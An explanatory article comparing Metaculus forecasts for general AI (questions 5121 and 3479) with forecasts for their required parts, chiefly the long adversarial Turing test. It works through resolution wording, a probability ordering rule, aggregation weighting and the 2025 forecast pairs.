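# Do Metaculus forecasts for general AI agree with the forecasts for its required parts?

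## The two general AI questions and the separate questions on their parts

Metaculus is a website where users forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. Two of its questions are about when general artificial intelligence will arrive, meaning roughly a machine with the same broad range of abilities as a person. Each question lists four requirements and resolves (the site's term for settling a question) only once a single AI system has met all four. The forecasts are therefore for something narrower than general AI, although journalists and researchers often quote the dates as estimates of when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will exist.

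A question of this kind is a composite question, and each requirement it lists is a part. Metaculus users also forecast some of the parts, or things close to them, in separate questions. The two sets of forecasts can be checked against each other because the whole cannot arrive before its last part. The check is only as reliable as the match between the questions' wordings, some of which have changed over the years.

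### How Metaculus users forecast a date

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster picks one probability with a slider. A date question takes more work because the forecaster has to spread 100% of probability over a range of possible dates. Sliders set the position and width of the probability curve, and a forecaster with two scenarios in mind can combine two weighted curves.

The entry panel then shows three dates read off the curve, the median and the two quartiles. The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the quartiles are the dates by which it gives 25% and 75%. If a forecaster gives some invention a 25% chance of arriving within 8 years, a 50% chance within 20, and a 75% chance within 50, the median is 20 years away and the quartiles are 8 and 50 years away. The upper quartile is 30 years from the median, while the lower quartile is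 only 12 years from it. Forecasts of technology are often uneven in this way, because an invention can come only so much sooner than expected but can come very much later.

Some probability can also fall outside the range. The range for the general AI question (number 5121) ends on 25 December 2199. One saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, from when 1,421 people had forecast, shows 2.3% of the probability after that date, which covers "never" as well as "later". The weakly general AI question (number 3479) has a similar remainder after 2200, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) also shows 0.1% before March 2020, which is too little to matter in practice.

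The community prediction is Metaculus's combined forecast from everyone who has forecast on a question. The site shows it as a median date, with the two quartiles of the combined probability curve in brackets. A wide bracket can come from disagreement between forecasters, from uncertainty within each forecaster's own curve, or from both. In *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post that compares forecasts of this kind, Ånestrand (2025) mistakenly describes the bracketed dates as the quartiles of the individual predictions, which would mean that a quarter of the forecasters had named a date earlier than the lower quartile.

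The number beside each question is how many people have forecast on it, and each person may forecast as often as they like. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* reports that by June 2022, 497 people had made 1,540 predictions on the weakly general AI question, about three each. The number of forecasters grows over time, so it helps put undated copies of a question in chronological order.

### The general AI question

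Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, wrote question 5121. Metaculus' entry for it (2020) gives an opening date of 23 August 2020. By March 2026 about 1,800 people had forecast on it and left 650 comments. The fullest text of the requirements survives in a mirror on Manifold, a site where users trade on forecasts with play money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces these four:

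- A two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from human participants. The participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask hard questions that favour the humans and to expose the machine.
- Robotic assembly. With suitable actuators (motors, arms, grippers) and instructions written for people, the system must put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, of the kind on sale around 2021, or something equivalent. It must do so without human help.
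- An exam benchmark, the question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that researchers know as MMLU. It covers 57 subjects, and the mirror has the older threshold: at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- A coding benchmark. On the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, the system must reach 90% "top-1 strict accuracy". Top-1 means that only one answer per problem counts, so a developer cannot generate a hundred programs and submit the best. Strict means that the program must pass every test case.

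The exam and coding parts have numerical thresholds that anyone with the dataset can check, but the Turing test and assembly parts depend on judgement. The question requires a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test, yet one successful demonstration is enough, and a sufficiently similar test also counts if Metaculus's administrators think it is well designed. The assembly part also needs only one demonstration, and a similar one counts. A standalone question with stricter rules could therefore stay open after the corresponding part of question 5121 is judged to have been met.

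The question resolves in one of three ways, whichever happens first. Someone can directly demonstrate a system that meets all four requirements, the developers of an existing system can state confidently and credibly that it can meet them, or a special committee can decide by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith. The recorded date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the decision comes months later.

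The developers' statement matters most for any comparison with standalone questions. A laboratory could credibly announce that its system can do all four things without publishing a Turing test or filming a robot working on the car. Question 5121 could then resolve while a question that depends on a published test of one part remained open. The two questions would have resolved differently because they accept different evidence, though it would look as if general AI had arrived before one of its required parts.

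### The weakly general AI question

Question 3479 is older by seven months. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened it on 18 January 2020; the name is the account of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. By late October 2025 about 1,700 people had forecast on it. His introduction explains the purpose. Surveys of AI researchers had produced enormously wide ranges for the arrival of human-level AI, and he hoped that the site's users could narrow them. He tied the definition to tests that already existed:

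- A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a long-running competition for conversational programs. The system must be able to pass it reliably.
- At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Winogrande, a larger dataset of the same kind, would count, and so would others on which people score 90% or more.
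- A mathematics score at the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant 600 points. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are fair game.
- The 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must learn it from the screen image and the standard controls and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of real-time play or the equivalent.

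Two of these parts set conditions on how the system learns as well as on what it can do. A model trained on every published SAT paper fails the mathematics part whatever its score, and a program that needs thousands of hours of play fails the game part even if it clears every room. Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so a developer's statement may be the only practical evidence that it meets the SAT condition.

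Question 3479 describes its four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. Question 5121 instead says "at least some humans", which suggests that Barnett meant to set a much higher standard. Question 3479 can be resolved by a demonstration or by a credible statement from the developers. Aguirre and two experts vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies, whereas the committee for 5121 can resolve the question by itself.

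### One system for all four parts

Both questions require "a single unified software system". Without that requirement, a company could combine a chatbot, a robot controller, an exam solver and a game player under one name and claim that the combination qualified. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) summarizes the rule as "it isn't just four different ad hoc AIs cobbled together".

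To count as unified, the system must be able to talk about what it does. Under question 3479, it might explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd sentence, or report its progress and name objects during the game. Under 5121, it might explain an exam answer, or describe the parts of the car while building it. According to both texts, this requirement is meant only to rule out a set of specialised sub-systems, not to add a demand for introspection.

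That leaves much to the judges' discretion. A language model might plan the assembly of the car, hand each movement to a separately trained motor controller, and describe every step fluently. This setup would satisfy the examples in the text, but three reasonable committee members could disagree about whether it is one system or two cobbled together.

General AI can't arrive before the last of its required parts, and it may arrive later because a single system must do them all. If one laboratory's model passes the Turing test and another's robot builds the car, both parts have been achieved but general AI has not.

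### How the wording changed

The best-documented edit removed a condition from the exam part of 5121. In the post of 4 February 2025, Ånestrand quotes two conditions, 75% in every subject and 90% on average. A copy of the question that Metaculus served on 15 March 2026 has only the 90% average. The 75% minimum was removed between those dates, but the exact date is unknown.

The new version is easier. Any system that met the old threshold also meets the new one, but a model could now score 40% in one of the 57 subjects and still average 90% if it scored about 91% in the rest. Convenience is one plausible motive, since developers who report MMLU results usually give only the average. Ånestrand noted in the same post that most of the best models at the time had no published score on either MMLU or APPS.

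The March 2026 text also links readers who want to see the model car to an Internet Archive snapshot of the manufacturer's assembly guides. The snapshot dates from 9 January 2025, so somebody must have added the link after that day, perhaps in the same round of changes. The assembly requirement itself has the same wording as in the older mirror.

The requirements of 5121 must have changed more deeply earlier on, because some of them refer to things that did not exist on the question's listed opening date in August 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the paper behind the exam benchmark the following month, and APPS did not appear until May 2021. A comment of 8 October 2020 under Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020) invites readers to send ideas for "Matt Barnett's new question", very probably 5121, while the feedback period was still open. The August date may therefore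 be when a draft was created. That would explain the exam benchmark but not APPS, which must have been added at least seven months after the comment. Forecasters in the question's first months were therefore predicting a different list of requirements from the present one.

The titles also changed. An early copy of 3479, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, defines "an artificial general intelligence" by the same four requirements. In one paragraph, the author concedes that AGI is hard to define and that his benchmarks set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question on human-machine parity. Astral Codex Ten still called 3479 the "first AGI" question in February 2021. By March 2023, when it was reposted under the heading Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020),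 the title had become "weakly general AI", the definition covered only an "AI system", and the paragraph about the lower bar had been removed. The four thresholds had not changed, including the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

Question 5121 began as the stricter of the two general AI questions. The web address of a Metaculus copy with 1,437 forecasters still contains an older title ending in "stronger operationalization", meaning a stricter way to make the idea testable. In June 2022, Transpolitica called the question "Date of Artificial General Intelligence".

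Renaming 3479 addressed a complaint about its criteria. In the October 2020 discussion under Linch's post, Matthew van der Merwe pointed out that they were far from what most people mean by AGI, and wondered how many forecasters had read them. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, suspected that most Metaculus users do watch for gaps between a question's wording and its intent, but neither commenter offered data. A forecaster who answered based on the old title without reading the criteria would have been predicting the date of a much bigger event than the one that resolves the question.

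The surviving copies show no sign that the closing dates changed. Question 5121 closes on 24 December 2199 in the copy with 1,499 forecasters, and the range in the older copies, with 1,421 and 1,437 forecasters, has a matching end date. Question 3479 closes on 1 January 2200 in both the copy with 1,674 forecasters and the October 2025 copy. The March 2026 page for 5121 draws its curve on an axis that stops at 2079, but this may only be a display choice.

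### Which parts have a question of their own

The best-known standalone question is number 11861, the long Turing test question, which opened in July 2022. Barnett also wrote it and recommended it as a clearer definition of AGI than his earlier list. It is similar but not identical to the Turing part of 5121, so it is a proxy for that part.

The text of 3479 mentions two more questions, a "closely-related question" on Montezuma's Revenge and the question on human-machine parity from the deleted paragraph. The parity question involves an adversarial test and is closest to the Loebner part. The criteria mention no separate question for the remaining five parts, so any comparison for those has to rely on whatever related forecasts exist elsewhere.

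| Composite question | Part | Standalone question | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI (5121) | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Long Turing test, 11861, opened July 2022 | Similar: stricter on judges, looser on media |
| General AI (5121) | Assembly of a model car | None mentioned in the criteria | – |
| General AI (5121) | MMLU exam benchmark | None mentioned in the criteria | – |
| General AI (5121) | APPS coding benchmark | None mentioned in the criteria | – |
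| Weakly general AI (3479) | Loebner Silver Prize type of Turing test | Human-machine parity in an adversarial test | Similar, probably stricter |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | Winograd schemas | None mentioned in the criteria | – |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | SAT mathematics | None mentioned in the criteria | – |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | Montezuma's Revenge | Question on the same game, linked from the criteria | Similar |

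## What the date of the last part implies for the date of the whole

Comparing a general AI question with a standalone question about one of its parts means comparing their probability curves. General AI requires every part, so the probability that it arrives by a given date cannot be higher than the probability that any one part has arrived by then.

### The ordering rule

T₁ is the date on which some system first meets requirement 1, T₂ is the date for requirement 2, and so on, and T is the date of the whole. If different systems could meet different requirements, T would be the latest of the dates for the parts, max(T₁, …, Tₙ). Requiring a single system to meet them all can make T later than that, but not earlier.

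Forecasters don't know any of these dates, so they give probabilities instead. Let F(t) be the chance that the whole has arrived by date t, and Fᵢ(t) the chance that part i has. In every possible future where the whole exists by 2035, each part also exists by 2035. Some futures have a part without the whole, but none has the whole without the part. The chance of the whole by 2035 therefore can't exceed the chance of any part by 2035, and the same goes for every other date:

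F(t) ≤ min(F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)) for every t.

This is the ordering rule, and it holds regardless of how the parts affect one another. A pair of forecasts that breaks the rule is inconsistent, though a pair that obeys it can still be badly wrong.

Suppose someone gives the whole a 25% chance of arriving by 2031 but gives one of its required parts only 15%, and will bet at those odds. A bettor could buy a ticket from them for 15 cents that pays a dollar if the part arrives by 2031, and sell them a ticket for 25 cents that pays a dollar if the whole does. The bettor makes at least 10 cents, because whenever she has to pay out on the whole, she also collects on the part.

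The rule also applies to the dates Metaculus displays. If the median for the whole is 2040, every part must have at least a 50% chance by 2040, so no part can have a later median. The same argument works at 25% and 75%, so neither quartile of the whole can be earlier than the same quartile of any part. "Never" counts as later than every date. If a forecaster gives some part a 40% chance of never arriving, neither that part nor the whole can have an upper-quartile date.

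### Why the medians are not enough

Comparing the medians tests the rule only at the 50% probability level. The two curves may be in the right order there and in the wrong order elsewhere, particularly if the forecast for the whole is much more spread out than the forecast for a part.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla forecast when a household robot will first be able to clean, do the laundry and cook. They accept the same forecasts for each task but disagree about when one robot will be able to do all three.

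| Forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Laundry | 2030 | 2034 | 2044 |
| Cooking | 2033 | 2035 | 2038 |
| Earliest dates the rule allows for the whole | 2033 | 2035 | 2044 |
| Ana, whole | 2034 | 2038 | 2047 |
| Ben, whole | 2031 | 2036 | 2050 |
| Carla, whole | 2035 | 2037 | 2041 |

Cooking sets the earliest allowed date for the whole at the lower quartile and the median, but laundry sets it at the upper quartile because its forecast has a long tail. Someone who checked the whole only against cooking, the part with the latest median, would miss the later limit set by laundry.

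All three forecasts for the whole pass at the median, but only Ana's passes at every percentile. Ben gives the complete robot a 25% chance by 2031, when the forecast for cooking is still below 25%. His median passes because his curve is so wide, but that width also puts too much probability in the early years. Carla's curve is too narrow. She gives the complete robot a 75% chance by 2041, although laundry alone doesn't reach 75% until 2044.

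The three dates show that Ben's forecast breaks the rule but not by how much, since the chance of cooking by 2031 could be 24% or 5%. Sometimes the dates do give a minimum for the gap. If the upper quartile for a whole came before the median for one of its parts, the whole would have a 75% chance by the upper-quartile date and the part less than 50%, a gap of more than 25 percentage points.

Comparing the two curves at the same date is better than comparing only three pairs of dates, because the curves can cross between those dates even when all three pairs are in order. The chart on a Metaculus date question has a cumulative view that would reveal such a crossing. According to Metaculus's help pages, this view gives the probability that the event happens before any chosen point.

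The far ends of the curves deserve less trust. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about the site's 2022 questions on monkeypox, says that forecasters probably give little thought to what their curves imply beyond the median and quartiles. The infections forecast had a median of about 248,000 but a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. A violation at the 2% level may only reflect the shape of the curve that the sliders produce, whereas forecasters could see the number at the 25% level when they made the forecast.

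### How much later the whole should be

The ordering rule gives the earliest date for the whole. How much later the forecast should be depends on whether the parts tend to arrive together.

Suppose first that the parts all have the same forecast curve and are independent, meaning that learning the date of one would not change the forecast for another. If each part has a chance p of having arrived by some date, the chance that all n have arrived is pⁿ. For the whole to reach 50%, p has to be about 71% with two parts (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5) and about 84% with four. The median date for a four-part whole is therefore each part's 84th percentile, the date by which that part has an 84% chance of having arrived.

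The effect on the lower quartile is even larger, since four independent parts must each reach a probability of 71% before the whole reaches 25%. If each part had a lower quartile of 2030 and an upper quartile of 2045, the lower quartile for the whole would be shortly before 2045.

The dates of the parts are probably not independent, because the abilities depend on the same research, computing power and investment. At the other extreme, the dates could be perfectly correlated, so that if one part comes early, they all do. The whole would then have the same median date as its parts. In an intermediate case, the dates follow bell curves and half of the variation in each comes from a shared cause. On the date when each of four parts has a 50% chance of having arrived, the whole has a 6% chance if the parts are independent, 20% in the intermediate case and 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

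F(t) divided by Fᵢ(t) is the chance that the whole has arrived by date t, given that part i has. For example, if the forecasts give a cooking robot a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a single robot that does everything a 30% chance, they imply a 60% chance that the second exists by 2035 if the first does. This figure exceeds 100% when the forecasts violate the ordering rule.

If the whole has the same median as its latest part, the figure is 100% on that date. The rule allows this, but it is a strong claim. It means that if the latest part has arrived by then, the other parts have certainly arrived too, and combining them in one system has caused no delay. That is close to reasonable when one part is far harder than the others. Suppose the parts are independent. If the other three each have a 98% chance of arriving by the latest part's median date, the whole has a 47% chance, so its median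 is only slightly later. If the other three each have only an 80% chance, the whole has a 26% chance, and a shared median would require the parts to be strongly dependent.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's forecast, which passed the check. She gives cooking a 75% chance by 2038, laundry between 50% and 75%, and cleaning more than 75%. If the parts were independent, the whole would have a chance of between 28% and 56% by then, before allowing for any difficulty in building one robot that does all three. Ana gives it 50%, so she probably expects progress on the parts to be at least somewhat correlated.

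There is also a limit on how late the whole can be, but only when it is a pure maximum with no one-system requirement. The whole is missing on a given date only if at least one part is missing, and the chance of that can't exceed the parts' separate chances of being missing, added together. Rearranged, this gives

F(t) ≥ max(0, F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t) − (n − 1)).

If each of four parts has a 90% chance of being achieved by some date, each has a 10% chance of being missing. The chance that at least one is missing is therefore at most 40%, so the whole has at least a 60% chance. This minimum shrinks quickly as the probabilities fall, and at 75% for each part it is zero, which makes it useless.

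The one-system requirement removes this limit. A forecaster could be certain that by 2040 one laboratory will have a robot that cooks, another a robot that does laundry, and a third a robot that cleans, and still consistently give a 1% chance to a single robot that does all three by then. Forecasts for the parts of questions 5121 and 3479 can therefore show that the date for the whole is too early, but not that it is too late. A very late date might still be a poor forecast, but the argument against it would have to be about how hard it is to combine the abilities.

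### Combining many people's forecasts

If each person's forecasts follow the rule, the community prediction that combines them does too, as long as the same people answer both questions, each person has the same weight in both, and the combined forecast is the mean or median of their probabilities at each date.

Since everyone is consistent, the probability each person gives for the whole by any date is no higher than the probability they give for the part. If the site takes a weighted mean of each set of probabilities, the mean for the whole can't be higher than the mean for the part, because each person has the same weight in both.

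The proof for a weighted median takes one more step. Let m be the median probability for the whole. The people who gave the whole a probability of at least m hold at least half of the total weight. They all gave the part at least m too, so the median for the part can't be below m. For example, suppose three equally weighted people give the whole 10%, 30% and 60% by some date, and give the part 20%, 35% and 90%. The median is 30% for the whole and 35% for the part, and the mean is 33% for the whole and 48% for the part.

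A site could also average dates instead of probabilities, such as everyone's 25% dates. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, call this horizontal averaging, and they call averaging probabilities vertical averaging. With horizontal averaging, the average date for the whole is also no earlier than the average date for the part, since this is true of each person's dates. The choice of method affects the quartiles, because vertical averaging gives a more spread-out forecast, so both questions should use the same one.

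A less obvious method of combining forecasts can break the order even when every forecaster's own forecasts are consistent. The site could take the median height of everyone's density curves (the humped curves that forecasters work with) at each date, then rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%. The rescaling can raise the forecast for the whole by more than the forecast for the part.

Metaculus describes the community prediction as based on the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency. In the help pages' example for yes-or-no questions, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% combine to the median, 60%, rather than the mean, 53%. The help pages don't explain how the site combines whole curves on a date question. The proof applies if the site takes a mean or a median of the cumulative curves at each date.

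The weights are a bigger concern. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight, with forecast number n weighted in proportion to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest 60 or so have half of the total weight (own arithmetic). The numbering is separate for each question, so the relative weights of two people who have forecast on both questions can differ greatly between them just because the two people last updated their forecasts in a different order.

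If forecasters' weights differ between the two questions, the combined forecasts can make the whole more likely than its part even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose Dev gives the whole 10% and the part 20% by some date, and Ella gives them 60% and 70%. If Ella has 80% of the weight on the whole but only 20% on the part, a weighted mean gives the whole 50% and the part 30%. Ella might have gained the extra weight by resubmitting her forecast without changing her mind. In *Metaculus' now you can reaffirm your predictions*, the site introduced a button that resubmits a user's old forecast as a new one, and told users that this should improve the combined forecasts because recent forecasts weigh more.

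Forecasts also expire sooner on some questions than on others. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. If the lifetime runs from opening to the scheduled closing date, a forecast lasts about 18 years on the general AI question and two years on a question that stays open for 20 (own arithmetic). A violation between two community predictions therefore shows that the predictions are inconsistent with each other, but not that any individual forecaster holds inconsistent views.

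### Subtracting medians

The order of the median dates for a part and for the whole is meaningful. But the difference between them can be a very misleading estimate of the expected wait from one to the other, even when both forecasts come from one consistent person.

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Part arrives | Whole arrives | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
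| B | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median date is 2032 for the part and 2041 for the whole, a difference of nine years, but the median wait between the part and the whole is one year. The median for the part comes from future B and the median for the whole comes from future C, so the nine-year difference isn't the wait in either future.

The same problem arises between the two general AI questions. The median forecast for the number of months between two milestones can be well below or above the difference between their median dates, and this alone doesn't make the forecasts inconsistent.

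Means don't have this problem. In the example, the mean dates are 2034 and 2038, and the mean wait is the difference between them, four years. But calculating a mean requires a date for every possible outcome, and part of the probability on the general AI questions falls beyond the end of the range, where there is no date to average. Even if every outcome had a date, a few percent of probability spread over the distant future could move the mean by decades. A commenter on *Metaculus and medians* used question 3479 as an example of a forecast for which an expected value would be silly.

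### What a valid check needs

The ordering rule applies only if the whole logically requires the event in the standalone question. It doesn't apply just because the event seems easier or most people expect it to come first. For example, the general AI question (5121) sounds harder than the weakly general one, but the rule doesn't apply between them, because a system could meet all the requirements of 5121 without playing Montezuma's Revenge, which the weakly general question requires.

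How the rule applies to a proxy depends on whether the proxy's requirement is easier or harder than the part's. If anything that meets the part must also meet the proxy, the whole requires the proxy too, and the rule applies in full. A harder proxy can arrive after the whole without contradiction. Many proxies are harder in some respects and easier in others, so if one is forecast to arrive after the whole, that is a reason to check the wording before drawing a conclusion. Different rules of evidence, such as those on developers' statements, can also produce this order.

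The forecasts also have to come from the same day, or at least the same week. If the forecast for the part is from autumn and the forecast for the whole is from the following spring, news in between could make the whole seem to be expected before the part, even if the forecasts were never in that order on any single day.

Finally, the date ranges have to be compatible. Some Metaculus questions have a closed upper limit, so forecasters can't put any probability after the last date. If a question on the whole closed its range at 2050, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance by then would have to enter 100%, and the forecast would look far too early next to one for a part with an open range. A closed range on the part makes the part look too early instead, which can hide a real violation. Open ranges avoid this problem, but a quartile can still lie beyond the end of one range, and then only the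 dates that both questions cover can be compared.

Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between the forecasts for a part and the whole in the early years aren't worth interpreting, because they may arise only from the different lengths of the two date ranges. According to *Metaculus' Scores FAQ*, the site adds a uniform layer of probability, with a height of 0.01, to every forecast curve. If that amounts to about 1% of probability over the whole range and the date scale is even, the layer adds about 0.25 percentage points over the first five years of a 20-year range, but only about 0.03 points over the first five years of a 180-year range (own arithmetic).

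## The adversarial Turing test

Of the four parts of the general AI question (5121), only the two-hour Turing test has a well-known standalone question, the long Turing test question (11861). That question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), opened on 19 July 2022, almost two years after 5121. The two wordings differ enough that a system could pass one version of the test and fail the other.

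### The two tests, clause by clause

Question 11861 defines each adjective in its title. A Turing test is "long" if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is "informed" if all judges and human participants have an expert-level understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. It is "adversarial" if, in good faith, the judges try to unmask the AI and the human participants try to show that they are human.

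| Clause | Turing part of 5121 | Long Turing test, 11861 | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours | About equal |
| Media | Text, images and audio files | Any, provided that natural language is allowed | 11861 |
| Judges | Have instructions to ask hard questions | Must be experts on current AI | 5121 |
| Human participants | No stated expertise | Must be experts on current AI | 5121 |
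| Pass mark | None stated; the system must pass "reliably", but one demonstration is enough | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the human participants | Unclear |
| Evidence | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a committee vote | A credible published document about a test that took place | 5121 |
| System | Must also meet the other three requirements | Any AI, including one built only for conversation | 11861 |

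The demand for experts is probably the biggest difference. An ordinary judge might ask about childhood memories or last night's football, and a language model can invent answers to those questions. A judge who studies these systems knows which questions they get wrong and has two hours to ask them. The human participants are also harder to compete with, because experts can show they are human by doing things they know a model does badly. Question 5121 has none of these requirements. A well-designed test with ordinary judges could satisfy it, so general AI could arrive before any system passes the long Turing test. Forecasts that put the two events in that order would not contradict each other.

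The rule on media has the opposite effect. Under 5121, a judge could send a photograph and ask what is odd about it, or ask for a voice recording. A text-only test is enough for 11861, so a system that writes perfectly but cannot handle pictures or sound could pass that test and still fail the one required by 5121.

The pass mark in question 11861 is more lenient than it looks. In Barnett's example, five humans and one AI take part, and the AI passes if at least half the judges name a human as their best guess for the impostor. Judges who guessed at random would name the AI one time in six, so the AI can pass even if judges identify it at three times the rate expected by chance (own arithmetic). With only one human participant, the same rule is much harder to meet, because at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than that person. An organiser could therefore make the test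 easier or harder by changing the number of human participants.

The two-hour rule is also ambiguous. The AI has to communicate "with judges" for two hours, which could mean two hours with each judge or half an hour with each of four judges. The second arrangement would be much easier for the AI, because no judge would have time to return to an earlier answer and look for a contradiction.

Question 11861 requires stricter evidence than 5121. It resolves on the date that a credible document about a passed test is published, and Metaculus's administrators say they will try to exclude tests that involved cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. A laboratory that tested its own model might have a conflict of interest, but its credible statement about what its system can do would be sufficient evidence for 5121.

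11861 is harder than the Turing part in some respects and easier in others, so neither a pass nor a failure under the ordering rule is conclusive by itself. On balance 11861 looks harder, so a pass is more informative than a failure.

### The forecasts in 2025

Forecasts for both questions are available from February and late October 2025. The February forecasts come from copies of the two Metaculus questions. For late October, the general AI forecast appears in a list beside Anthony's weakly general AI question, and the long Turing test forecast appears in a similar list on another page, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

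| Period and question | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, long Turing test | 23 May 2026 | 4 Dec 2028 | 19 Aug 2033 | 171 |
| February 2025, general AI | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 | 1,499 |
| Late October 2025, long Turing test | 9 Nov 2026 | 10 May 2029 | Oct 2033 | 175 |
| Late October 2025, general AI | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | about 1,800 |

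Both pairs pass at all three points.

The February pair of forecasts is consistent in the early years, but only narrowly. A straight line between the displayed dates gives the long Turing test a 29% chance by 10 October 2026, when general AI reaches 25%, and a 57% chance by 4 April 2030, when general AI reaches 50% (own arithmetic). The four-point margin at the first date is small, given that the two saved pages may not show forecasts from the same day. But at the beginning of that month Ånestrand recorded slightly later quartiles for general AI, 28 December 2026 and 27 March 2039, which widen the margin.

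In October the margin was much wider. The same method gives the long Turing test a 44% chance by 13 October 2028, compared with 25% for general AI, and a 73% chance by mid-June 2033, compared with 50% (own arithmetic).

If general AI requires passing a test of this kind, the February forecasts implied an 88% chance that general AI would exist by April 2030, given that an AI had passed the long Turing test by then. That is high, considering that general AI also requires robotic assembly, which Ånestrand thought was probably the limiting factor. The October forecasts implied that the same conditional probability was 68% for June 2033.

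Nearly all of the change came from the general AI question. Its median moved 38 months later between the two periods, while the median for the long Turing test moved five months. One possible reason is that forecasters had become more pessimistic about the other parts or about combining them. Another is that few people were paying attention to question 11861, which gained only four forecasters in that time, compared with about 300 for the general AI question. An intermediate copy of the bet question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), shows the long Turing test at 11 April 2029 with 174 forecasters, so the date had hardly moved by then.

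Old forecasts also stay in the combined forecast for a long time. Question 11861 closes on 1 January 2100, so under Metaculus's default time limit a forecast from the opening day would count until early 2030. The newest 17 or so of the 175 forecasts carry half the total weight (own arithmetic). The median could shift noticeably if a handful of people returned to the question, and it can stay the same despite a lot of news if they don't.

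The October result holds even if the long Turing test forecast was stale. If fresh forecasts had moved each of its three dates as far as the corresponding general AI date had moved since February, its median would have been in early 2032 and its quartiles in May 2028 and October 2040, each still earlier than the matching date for general AI (own arithmetic).

### Before and after 2025

The general AI forecast was far less stable in 2022. Its median was 28 June 2036 at one point in July, 30 July 2043 in September, and 13 March 2038 some months later. Question 11861 was already open for most of that time, but there is no forecast for the long Turing test from the same weeks to compare with these dates. The general AI forecast may or may not have been earlier than the Turing test forecast at some point during these changes.

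Medians from different weeks can't be usefully compared here, because the general AI median moved by seven years within about two months, more than the difference between the two medians in either of the 2025 pairs. If the median for the long Turing test had stayed at a hypothetical 2040, it would have been later than the general AI median in July and earlier in September.

The text of Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market on a high-quality Turing test, includes a Metaculus median from the years that followed, which was July 2028 when the market opened. The text connects this median to the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, discussed below, but Metaculus's question on the bet is a yes-or-no question and has no median date. The median is probably from question 11861, which the text also links to. Without the market's opening date, the median can't be compared with a general AI forecast from the same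 time.

The two Metaculus lists from 2026 include the general AI question but not the long Turing test, so the forecasts can't be compared for that year. On 20 June 2026, the median forecast for general AI was February 2033, with quartiles of 20 March 2029 and June 2041. A later copy, which shows 670 comments on the question instead of 654, gives a much earlier median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036.

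To break the order, the long Turing test forecast would need its median to move 18 months later than it was in October 2025, which would make it later than the newest general AI median. Its lower quartile would have to move more than 16 months later and its upper quartile about three years later (own arithmetic). Forecasters would have to become more doubtful about the Turing test while becoming more optimistic about general AI, which includes a Turing test. That seems unlikely, although neglect of the smaller question can produce strange results.

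So no same-week pair shows general AI first, but there are only two such pairs and both are from 2025.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Forecasters on another Metaculus question give a much higher probability to an AI passing a demanding Turing test soon. The question concerns a public bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Barnett opened the question in May 2020, and in late October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030.

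The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts long-term public bets, will arrange the test and use the result to decide who wins the bet. No other Turing test counts, according to the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which also quotes some of the rules. The judges and candidates exchange text messages, as in an online chat of 2001. Each of the three judges interviews four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours each.

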